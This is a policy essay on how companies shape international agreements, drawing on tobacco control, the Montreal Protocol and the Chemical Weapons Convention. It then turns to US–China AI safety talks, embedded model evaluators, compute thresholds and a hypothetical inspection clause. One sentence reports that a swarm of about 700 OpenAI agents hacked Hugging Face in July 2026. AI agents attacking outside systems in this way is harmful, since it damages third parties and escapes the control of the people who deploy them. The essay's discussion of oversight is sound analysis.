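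The industry can get round the rule in several ways, such as by approaching another ministry. A finance ministry worried about tax revenue, or an agriculture ministry with tobacco farmers to support, may welcome a company that the health ministry refuses to meet. *Advancing whole-of-government approaches to tobacco control* (Barry, Abdullah and colleagues, 2022) examines Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India and Uganda, and links limits on interference to the difficulty of coordinating policy across government. Some governments own tobacco companies, and China's is the largest.

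Companies can also work through organisations with more appealing names. In 2017 Philip Morris International promised to fund a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The WHO said it would not work with the foundation and advised governments to do the same.

Companies have also used trade and investment law to challenge health rules. Philip Morris challenged Australia's plain packaging law under an investment treaty with Hong Kong, after moving its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary. The arbitrators dismissed the case in 2015 because they considered that move an abuse of the treaty, and Uruguay won a similar case the following year. But New Zealand had delayed its own plain packaging law to see how Australia fared. An industry excluded by a health treaty can therefore still delay a health law by using an agreement that different officials negotiated.

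Governments could exclude the tobacco industry because it had little that they needed. A health ministry can raise taxes, ban advertising and forbid smoking in restaurants without any company data. The industry had also lost the public's trust, especially after American lawsuits in the 1990s forced companies to release internal papers showing how they had misled people about the risks of smoking. And no compromise would have satisfied both sides, since a successful treaty means fewer cigarettes sold. The rule suits e-cigarettes less well, because their makers hold much of the information about new devices and present them as a safer substitute.

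### Company experts on the Montreal Protocol's panel

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, and to clean electronics. To set a date for ending each use, governments had to know whether a substitute would work, and the people who knew mostly worked for the companies that made or used the chemicals.

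Governments in the Montreal Protocol get technical and economic information from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. They adopted its terms of reference in 1989 and last rewrote them in 2012. Committees of specialists, each covering a group of uses, report to the panel. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, the panel "does not recommend policy" and may not judge national plans.

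Asthma inhalers, many of which once used CFCs to propel the medicine, are an example of this split. The specialists could report which replacements worked, how long drug regulators would take to approve them and what quantity of CFCs patients needed in the meantime. Governments then decided how much to allow, so a company scientist could influence the estimate but had no vote on the exemption.

The division is not strict, because few governments will vote to end a use earlier than a panel reports is possible. The news service IISD describes the expert panels as the foundation for the Protocol's negotiations, so a bias in their reports could easily pass into the rules.

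The safeguard against bias is disclosure. In their 2012 decision, reproduced by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, governments noted the conflict of interest procedures of the UN's climate science panel and of a treaty on persistent pollutants, and adopted guidelines for their panel. Members declare their interests every year, and the Secretariat publishes the declarations. One committee co-chair declares consulting work for government and industry. Another, listed in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP members*, has long worked with users of methyl bromide, a pesticide that the Protocol controls. Members may have to stand aside from particular work, but a commercial tie alone does not disqualify them.

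Methyl bromide caused the panel's most serious dispute over bias. Rich countries agreed to stop using it by 2005, except where farmers had no workable alternative. American growers of crops such as strawberries and tomatoes said they had none, and the United States requested large exemptions. Environmental groups complained that the specialists on the committee that assessed such requests were too close to the growers. In 2004 governments reviewed the committee's procedures. The argument was hard to settle because deciding whether an alternative was workable meant judging both a technical question and how much extra cost a farmer should bear.

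Industry experts may also have influenced the treaty's choice of substitutes. *Strengthening the Global Regulation of Hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol* (du Toit, 2024) explains that the phase-out led to a large increase in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do little harm to ozone but include many potent greenhouse gases. CFC manufacturers also made HFCs, so their experts had a reason to favour HFCs over cheap unpatented alternatives such as hydrocarbons. That does not prove that they steered the panel. HFCs had real advantages, including that most of them don't burn easily, and the treaty aimed to protect ozone, not the climate. Governments did not agree to reduce HFCs until 2016.

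The Protocol's record is still very good. Governments repeatedly moved their deadlines earlier in the 1990s as the panel reported that substitutes were arriving faster than expected, and the Protocol has ended about 99 percent of the production and use of the chemicals it controls. Atmospheric scientists, a fund that paid poorer countries' costs, and restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out also contributed to this success.

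Substitutes probably made the biggest difference. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supported international limits in 1986 and announced two years later that it would stop making CFCs. A ban would create a market for the replacements it was developing, and an international rule would bind its competitors too. Companies that only used CFCs had no reason to defend them once something else worked, and electronics firms found that they could clean many circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. A committee that included both producers and users therefore had members who could spot each other's exaggerations. A panel drawn only from producers with nothing else to sell would have been far less trustworthy, whatever its terms of reference.

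Governments have since negotiated a similar UN panel on chemicals, waste and pollution. In *Conflicts of Interest in the Assessment of Chemicals, Waste, and Pollution*, Schäffer and colleagues (2023) called for the panel to have strict conflict of interest rules and regular audits. They also warned against confusing a financial or political conflict with the ordinary views that any expert holds. Audits would go further than published declarations, which identify an expert's clients but don't show whether the expert's advice favoured them.

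### Chemical companies and weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors check civilian chemical plants, because many ordinary chemicals can also be used to make weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient in some inks and can be turned into mustard gas in a simple step. To trace it, inspectors have to look inside private companies' factories.

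According to *Genesis and Historical Development*, an account by India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States proposed intrusive inspections in 1984, and the global chemical industry took an active part in the talks from 1986. Companies had good reasons to help. They made little or no money from chemical weapons, and Iraq's use of poison gas against Iran had embarrassed firms that had sold Iraq materials. Companies also wanted any inspections to be acceptable to them.

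Governments tested their ideas in real factories before they agreed on the treaty's text. In a trial inspection, officials acted as international inspectors at a working plant to find out what they needed to see and what the company could safely cover up. In February 1992 Australia reported on one such trial and a survey of its chemical industry to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty. Unlike lobbying, these trials gave negotiators evidence that both officials and companies had watched being produced.

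The trials did not settle how to monitor "other chemical production facilities", which a late paper from the Conference on Disarmament lists among the points still in dispute. These plants make ordinary chemicals that are not on the treaty's lists, but they could be adapted to make weapons. The final text sets lighter rules for them than for plants that handle listed chemicals, and it delayed their inspections until the convention had been in force for three years.

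The main worry was that inspections might expose trade secrets. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) concluded in 1993 that a trade-off was unavoidable, because inspectors need enough information to verify compliance and every extra detail might reveal a secret. It also thought that companies could reduce the risk by preparing for inspections.

The convention deals with this in an annex on confidential information, which, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, is as binding on governments as the main articles. Inspectors may collect only the information they need, staff sign secrecy agreements, and a commission handles disputes over leaks. When one government demands a surprise inspection in another country, the plant may also cover equipment, switch off computers and limit chemical tests to checking for banned or listed substances.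 A manufacturer could thus show that it had made no mustard gas without revealing the temperature or catalyst it uses for its own product.

This did not satisfy every company. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* lists the loss of trade secrets first among American companies' concerns, followed by legal liability, effects on trade and the cost of compliance. In April 1997 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the burden on business and the risk of industrial espionage. The senator who opened it called the treaty "dangerously flawed", and the witnesses included the president of the United States Business and Industrial Council. But the main trade association for American chemical makers supported ratification. The treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay out, so the association's members stood to lose exports if the United States did not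 join. The Senate approved the treaty about two weeks after the hearing, by 74 votes to 26.

The law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the treaty forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad and lets the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Other governments could copy either condition, which would weaken the system for everyone. Although industry had helped design the rules, its worries about secrecy reappeared at home after the negotiators had finished.

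The chemical industry's later position is consistent with its reasons for joining. In a paper for a review of the convention, the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) asked for controls that apply everywhere, protect confidential business information and treat competitors equally. These requests are self-interested, but the first strengthens the treaty, since a ban that some countries hadn't joined would leave gaps in enforcement. Campaigners and academics had also helped to build support for the treaty. Trapp (2012), who had worked for the organisation that runs the inspections, writes in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* that civil society's relationship with the convention changed markedly once it was in force.

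The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked well where it depends on companies. Inspectors have worked in private plants for more than two decades without any leak serious enough to turn the industry against them, and in 2023 governments finished destroying all the stockpiles they had declared. The worst violations came from Syria's government, which joined in 2013. Investigators later found that its air force had gone on using sarin and chlorine. Routine visits to commercial plants were unlikely to stop that, and in the convention's first 25 years no government used its power to demand a surprise inspection.

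The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspections. Governments spent years negotiating a system of checks, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspections would endanger confidential business information. American drug companies had opposed routine visits. They had more to lose than chemical makers did, since a chemical sample reveals little about how to make the product, while a few cells of a valuable microbe can be enough to grow more of it. Covering up equipment does little to prevent that kind of copying. Anyone inspecting an AI model's weights would have to solve a similar problem, because the weights can also be copied.

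## Participation rules for agreements on AI safety

No treaty yet provides for international inspection of AI models. By December 2026, governments were negotiating much more modest measures, and the most active talks were between the United States and China. Company executives are prominent in the public debate about these talks, but little is known about their role in them.

### What governments are negotiating

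Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not set one up. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The presidents met in Washington later that week and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another round of the dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, note that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

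The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the next round to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary listed neither subject. The governments also have not said who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what should happen after an alert.

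Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

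The word "incident" is undefined, and companies would have an interest in how it is defined. In July, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models. A broad definition might require Washington to tell Beijing about such an episode, while one limited to attacks on government systems would not. A developer in OpenAI's position would therefore have reason to prefer the narrower definition.

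These talks are also close to trade policy. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the September dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, which also deals with tariffs. Negotiators could therefore exchange a concession on AI for one on another subject, as they do in trade packages. So far, they have kept some subjects separate. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that chip export controls, for instance, were not part of the September talks.

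Company leaders have attended events around the talks but, as far as anyone has reported, have not taken part in the talks themselves. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk attended the White House state dinner for Xi, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, wrote that much the same group had gathered in Beijing in May. These events gave executives access to leaders, but not to a negotiating text. According to Lim and Kok, the proposed alert system lacks private-sector involvement. This is a practical weakness, because a government can warn another about a runaway model only if the developer has told it.

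On 23 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council for a global alert system, and Altman called for fast, shared incident reporting. Neither speech can have prompted the American proposal, which Bessent had announced three days earlier. The companies may have asked privately before that, but no such request appears in the public accounts.

### The UN, the summits and the treaty proposals

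Companies made their requests in public at that Security Council meeting, so the requests are easy to trace. Amodei proposed starting with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways to verify them. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said safeguards on closed American models had blocked the company's staff when they tried to use those models against the July attack, so they had turned to an open Chinese model. Roytburg (2026) reports both statements in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

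The UN's regular work on AI is slower. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue where governments, companies and campaign groups can exchange views. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel reports on evidence without prescribing policy, and neither body writes binding rules. The United States is unlikely to want more from them, since Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the country rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. China has launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

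Companies are the parties to the commitments that came out of the AI summits. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers, including Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish how they would measure severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. Each company sets its own threshold, and no government can enforce the promises. Negotiators may well start from these commitments when drafting a treaty, so companies could influence its text through wording they wrote for themselves.

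Researchers have proposed much stricter agreements. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed them in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and proposed their own "conditional" treaty. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computation would need audits of the model and of the developer's security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

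A non-profit organisation and an independent researcher wrote this proposal, with no visible involvement from companies. However, the review uses developers' own published policies and test reports as evidence.

The proposals differ most obviously in their thresholds. Those that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25, and an executive order by President Biden used 10^26 for its reporting rules. A company could escape the treaty without opposing it if it got a high enough threshold adopted.

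### How AI differs from trade

Trade officials depend on companies for information about markets but can check much of it, and a chemical weapons inspector can test a sample for a banned substance. Methods for testing AI models are much less settled. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a question can substantially change a model's score, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think current tests can certify a system as safe. Negotiators therefore have no agreed method for checking a developer's results.

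The burden of proof matters as much as who takes part in the negotiations. Righetti, a researcher cited in the review, looks for tests that would persuade policy-makers that a model is dangerous enough to justify stopping work on it. Miotti and Wasil would make the developer show that the model is safe. A developer can block action by withholding information if governments must prove danger, but if the developer must prove safety, withholding information delays its own product. A good clause on the burden of proof could therefore do more than advisory committees to get technical knowledge out of companies, though it would be hard to apply while nobody knows how to prove that a model is safe.

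Secrecy is also easier to justify in AI safety talks than in trade talks. Test results might show how a model helps to make a pathogen, and an incident report might reveal an unfixed software flaw. Officials are right to keep such material from the public, but that doesn't justify secrecy about a rule on which models need testing. Officials who have closed a meeting to protect dangerous information will be tempted to keep it closed when they discuss the rule.

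Companies' aims in an AI agreement are harder to predict. The software companies in the trade cases mostly wanted fewer restrictions abroad. AI developers may want that too, as the industry request for a USMCA ban on mandatory disclosure of model weights suggests. They may also gain from strict rules because, as Roytburg observes, a few well-funded companies can most easily meet extensive testing and verification requirements. Delangue told the Security Council that concentrated control of AI is a greater danger than powerful AI itself. Amodei's case for testing and Delangue's case for open models each suit the speaker's business. That doesn't make either of them wrong, but a negotiator who heard only one would get a lopsided picture.

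### The antitrust suit and a joint slowdown

The trade cases include no close parallel to a slowdown agreed among competitors. In September 2026 Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in AI development, and Altman said OpenAI had scaled back its own work. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, but Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

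The suspicion behind the suit is reasonable in principle. If four rivals all postpone their next models, each saves the cost of training one and none loses customers to the others, while subscribers wait longer for a better product. The same delay might prevent a disaster. The plaintiffs have not yet shown that anyone made an agreement, since executives who had read about the same security incidents could have reached similar views separately. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

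The suit matters for treaties because American law generally protects companies that lobby a government for a rule, even one that restricts competition. Developers that cannot agree among themselves to slow down without legal risk can ask governments to require it. That may be the best approach, because governments can weigh the public's interest and bind companies that would otherwise refuse. But negotiators should check which companies a pause would leave ahead. If a ban on large training runs began just after the leading companies had finished theirs, it would preserve their lead while it lasted.

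### Publishing proposals

A government could publish its proposals when it submits them to the other side, as the EU did in its trade talks with the United States. Outsiders could then point out errors in the text and trace who changed it. For an AI agreement, the government would publish the rules and keep test questions, incident reports and details of security weaknesses in a confidential annex.

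Publication could cause both diplomatic and domestic problems. Beijing might well object, as Washington did over its joint drafts with the EU. On 24 September, four days after Bessent had proposed the alert system, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is". Publication might have forced the administration to choose between the two positions, and officials might have dropped the alert system. As in the TPP dispute, the case for secrecy is stronger for tentative offers than for lasting rules.

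### Balanced and funded seats

Any advisory group on AI safety will attract people whose employers pay them to attend. The US trade committees show how lopsided membership can become, and how easily a new administration can undo a reform.

An AI agreement could do better if its founding text fixed each group's share of the seats. An American court found "fairly balanced" too vague to apply, but a judge or an auditor could check a rule that no more than a third of members may work for developers or have them as clients. The companies' seats also need balance, because developers of open models, developers of closed models and hospitals that buy from both would want different rules. Admission should not require every government's consent, a condition that probably kept some organisations out of the Council of Europe's talks.

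Some groups would need funding to take part, because reading drafts and attending meetings takes months of work. The EU already pays a trade union body and a small business body to take part in standards work. Funding would cost little compared with training one advanced model, but governments would have to decide who deserves it, and a group that depends on their grants may hesitate to criticise them. Adding participants also makes leaks more likely, and some would need training before they could contribute to a discussion of model testing.

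### A technical panel outside the drafting room

An AI agreement could separate an expert panel from the governments that decide policy, as the ozone treaty does. Negotiators could then use company engineers' knowledge without letting them help draft the agreement. The panel might report how well a test predicts dangerous behaviour or how much computation a certain capability requires, but it would not propose the thresholds in the agreement. Governments would send the panel written questions and publish both the questions and the answers, except for anything dangerous to make public.

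The separation between technical advice and policy is imperfect, as the ozone panel's dispute over pesticides showed. An AI panel would have to interpret words such as "severe" or "reliable", and that is partly a policy judgment. It could reduce the problem by giving a range and stating the assumptions behind it. Panels also take time, and there may not be enough experts who understand advanced models and have no ties to developers.

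The UN's scientific panel is an obvious starting point because its members already disclose their interests and don't prescribe policy. But it reports annually, which is too slow for negotiators who need an answer within weeks, and governments that distrust the UN may not want its help.

### Assessors inside the companies

A new source of technical knowledge appeared in late 2026, when Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own employees. The company compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential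 information and request delays (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

These assessors could tell a treaty panel things that only company staff used to know. They have also shown some independence. In November, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

But they cannot easily share what they know. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a small panel bound by secrecy. A treaty could require developers to let assessors give such a panel the full evidence, with penalties for leaks, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention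 protects what inspectors learn in factories.

The comparison with bank examiners also has limits. American bank examiners work for the government and have a legal right to see a bank's records, whereas these assessors depend on a company's permission and may soften a report to keep it. METR also works with both companies, so a mistake or bias of its own would affect what governments hear about both. Supervisors rotate bank examiners because they can become too sympathetic after years with the same staff, and AI assessors would need a similar rule. Negotiators should use the assessors to supplement a public inspectorate, not replace it.

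### Records of contacts

In the trade cases, the public learned of many private contacts only because somebody requested officials' emails. Officials working on an AI agreement could record the date, attendees and subject of every discussion about it with an outside organisation, and keep a copy of any wording the organisation suggested. The copies would be the most useful records for tracing influence, since a list of meetings cannot show whose wording ended up in the text.

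The rule on publishing meetings should apply to campaigners and assessors as well as companies. It should also cover ministers and their advisers, or lobbyists would talk to them instead. Publication would carry a security risk, because a foreign intelligence service could learn which company had reported a software flaw, and when. Officials could delay those entries. They might also write less down, as some did when the EU opened up its trade talks. Publishing meetings does not make them balanced, as the European Commission's register shows.

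### Limits on job moves

The emails that Senator Warren's office released are good evidence that former USTR officials get easy access to the agency, but weak evidence that an official changed a text in the hope of a job. No trade case in the record tests whether banning officials from taking such jobs would have produced different rules. Existing limits are uneven. For example, American law permanently bars former trade representatives and their deputies from lobbying for foreign governments, but its limits on approaching their old agency for an American company are mostly temporary.

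A broad ban on returning to industry after government work would be a mistake for AI. Few people can evaluate an advanced model, and many of them work for developers, so government institutes have to recruit from that group. An engineer who could not go back to industry for five years might never join an institute.

Narrower rules would do less harm. They could make negotiators wait a year or two before working for a company bound by the agreement, and report any job talks at once. People recruited from an AI developer would have to sell any shares in it and stay out of decisions that specifically affect it. Shares may matter more than future jobs, because a single clause could change the value of a private AI company by billions of dollars. Even these rules would deter some good candidates, and governments might have to pay negotiators during the waiting period.

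### Legal review of clauses on regulators' access

An AI agreement can provide for inspections that a trade agreement forbids. The USMCA's source code clause could stop a regulator from giving code to a private assessor, and the newer American tariff deals might also protect model weights.

Before a government signs either kind of agreement, its AI safety regulator and its lawyers should state in writing whether the regulator could examine a model's weights before release, whether it could bring in an outside assessor, and whether it could do so for every model above a threshold or only after a complaint. The government should then publish the answers. The EU seems to have confronted a conflict between an agreement and regulators' powers only while drafting its AI Act.

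Reviews take weeks, and cautious lawyers may flag too many conflicts, which could discourage a government from regulating at all. Reviewers also need to see confidential trade drafts, which trade ministries may be reluctant to share. A clause giving the AI agreement priority over earlier trade agreements would resolve many conflicts, but only among states that had joined both. An AI treaty between the United States, China and Canada, for instance, could not take away Mexico's rights under the USMCA.

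### Review dates

Rules based on computation go out of date quickly. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 8 × 10^25 calculations to train today, and better methods halve that figure every year. After three years it would take 10^25, and a year later a model with the same capability would fall below the EU's threshold. Miotti and Wasil propose a threshold that governments would review at least once a year. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Heim and Koessler think thresholds may need revising every couple of months.

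A fixed date also gives governments a chance to correct a clause that industry shaped in its favour, without anyone having to prove that it did. The EU's difficulty in correcting a possible gap in its code of practice shows why it helps to plan for corrections. Under the ozone treaty, a two-thirds majority can tighten the timetable for a chemical already under control, and the change binds every member without a new ratification, but adding a chemical requires a formal amendment. An AI agreement could similarly let governments vote on the threshold and the list of tests but require ratification for new duties.

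Each review also gives lobbyists another opportunity, as the USMCA review did in 2026. Companies can afford to come back every year, but a campaign group that lives on short grants may not. Frequent reviews therefore work better with funded seats. It would also help if a rule stayed in force until governments agreed on a replacement, so that nobody could weaken it by stalling.

### One inspection clause under three arrangements

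The following case is an illustration. The clause, the model and the changes are invented, and no government has proposed them.

Suppose negotiators begin with this sentence: "Each party shall inspect any AI model trained with more than 10^26 calculations before its release." A company used 8 × 10^25 calculations in a model's main training run and another 3 × 10^25 in further training to improve it, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The company plans to use the model in its own research for six months before selling it.

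| Part of the clause | Cleared industry advisors only | States only | Published draft with a separate technical panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which calculations count | The main training run | Left to each party | All training, including later improvement |
| When the inspection happens | Before commercial release | Before release, except for government use | Before release or extensive use inside the company |
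| What the inspector sees | The developer's test reports, under an industry standard | Whatever national law allows | The weights, under secrecy rules, and results from the panel's tests |
| What happens to the model | No inspection | Depends on its home government | Inspection before the six months of internal use |

If only industry advisors read the draft, each change could sound sensible. One engineer might correctly say that the main training run is the easiest part to measure, and propose counting only that. Another might propose defining "release" as a sale, because staff use unfinished models every day. Together, the two changes would exempt a model until it goes on sale and never count its training outside the main run.

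Advisors might instead push the threshold down so that it covers smaller rivals. If an inspection cost $2 million, it would add 0.2 percent to the cost of a $1 billion model and 40 percent to that of a $5 million one. But these advisors are also the most likely to notice a real mistake, such as a definition that would require a new inspection after every minor update.

If only states drafted the clause, officials might not know how much later training can improve a model, and might let each government choose its own method of counting. Security agencies would probably ask to exempt their own systems. Each government would then inspect its own developers in its own way, and the others would have to trust the result. Companies could still shape the clause by persuading their governments before the talks began. But this approach would be faster, and a vague text may be the only one that Washington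 and Beijing would both sign.

A panel asked how models gain their abilities would probably report that later training matters, and publishing a draft would give readers time to ask about the use of models inside the company. This arrangement has weaknesses. A developer that knows the threshold could plan a run just below it, at 9.9 × 10^25 calculations, so the panel's tests would have to count as well. If most of the panel came from companies that sell closed models, its tests might be stricter for open models. Developers would object, with some justification, that giving inspectors the weights creates a new risk of theft. Governments could also reject the panel's advice, or abandon the clause after a public campaign against it.

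The arrangements also differ in how much an outsider could find out later. If the final text counted only "the main training run", an outsider could use the published drafts, the panel's answers and the dated comments to find out when the phrase appeared and who had asked for it. If states had negotiated alone, finding this out would probably take a leak. If only cleared advisors had seen the draft, their comments would be confidential too, and the outsider could not tell whether the phrase came from an engineer, a lobbyist or the government's own lawyers.
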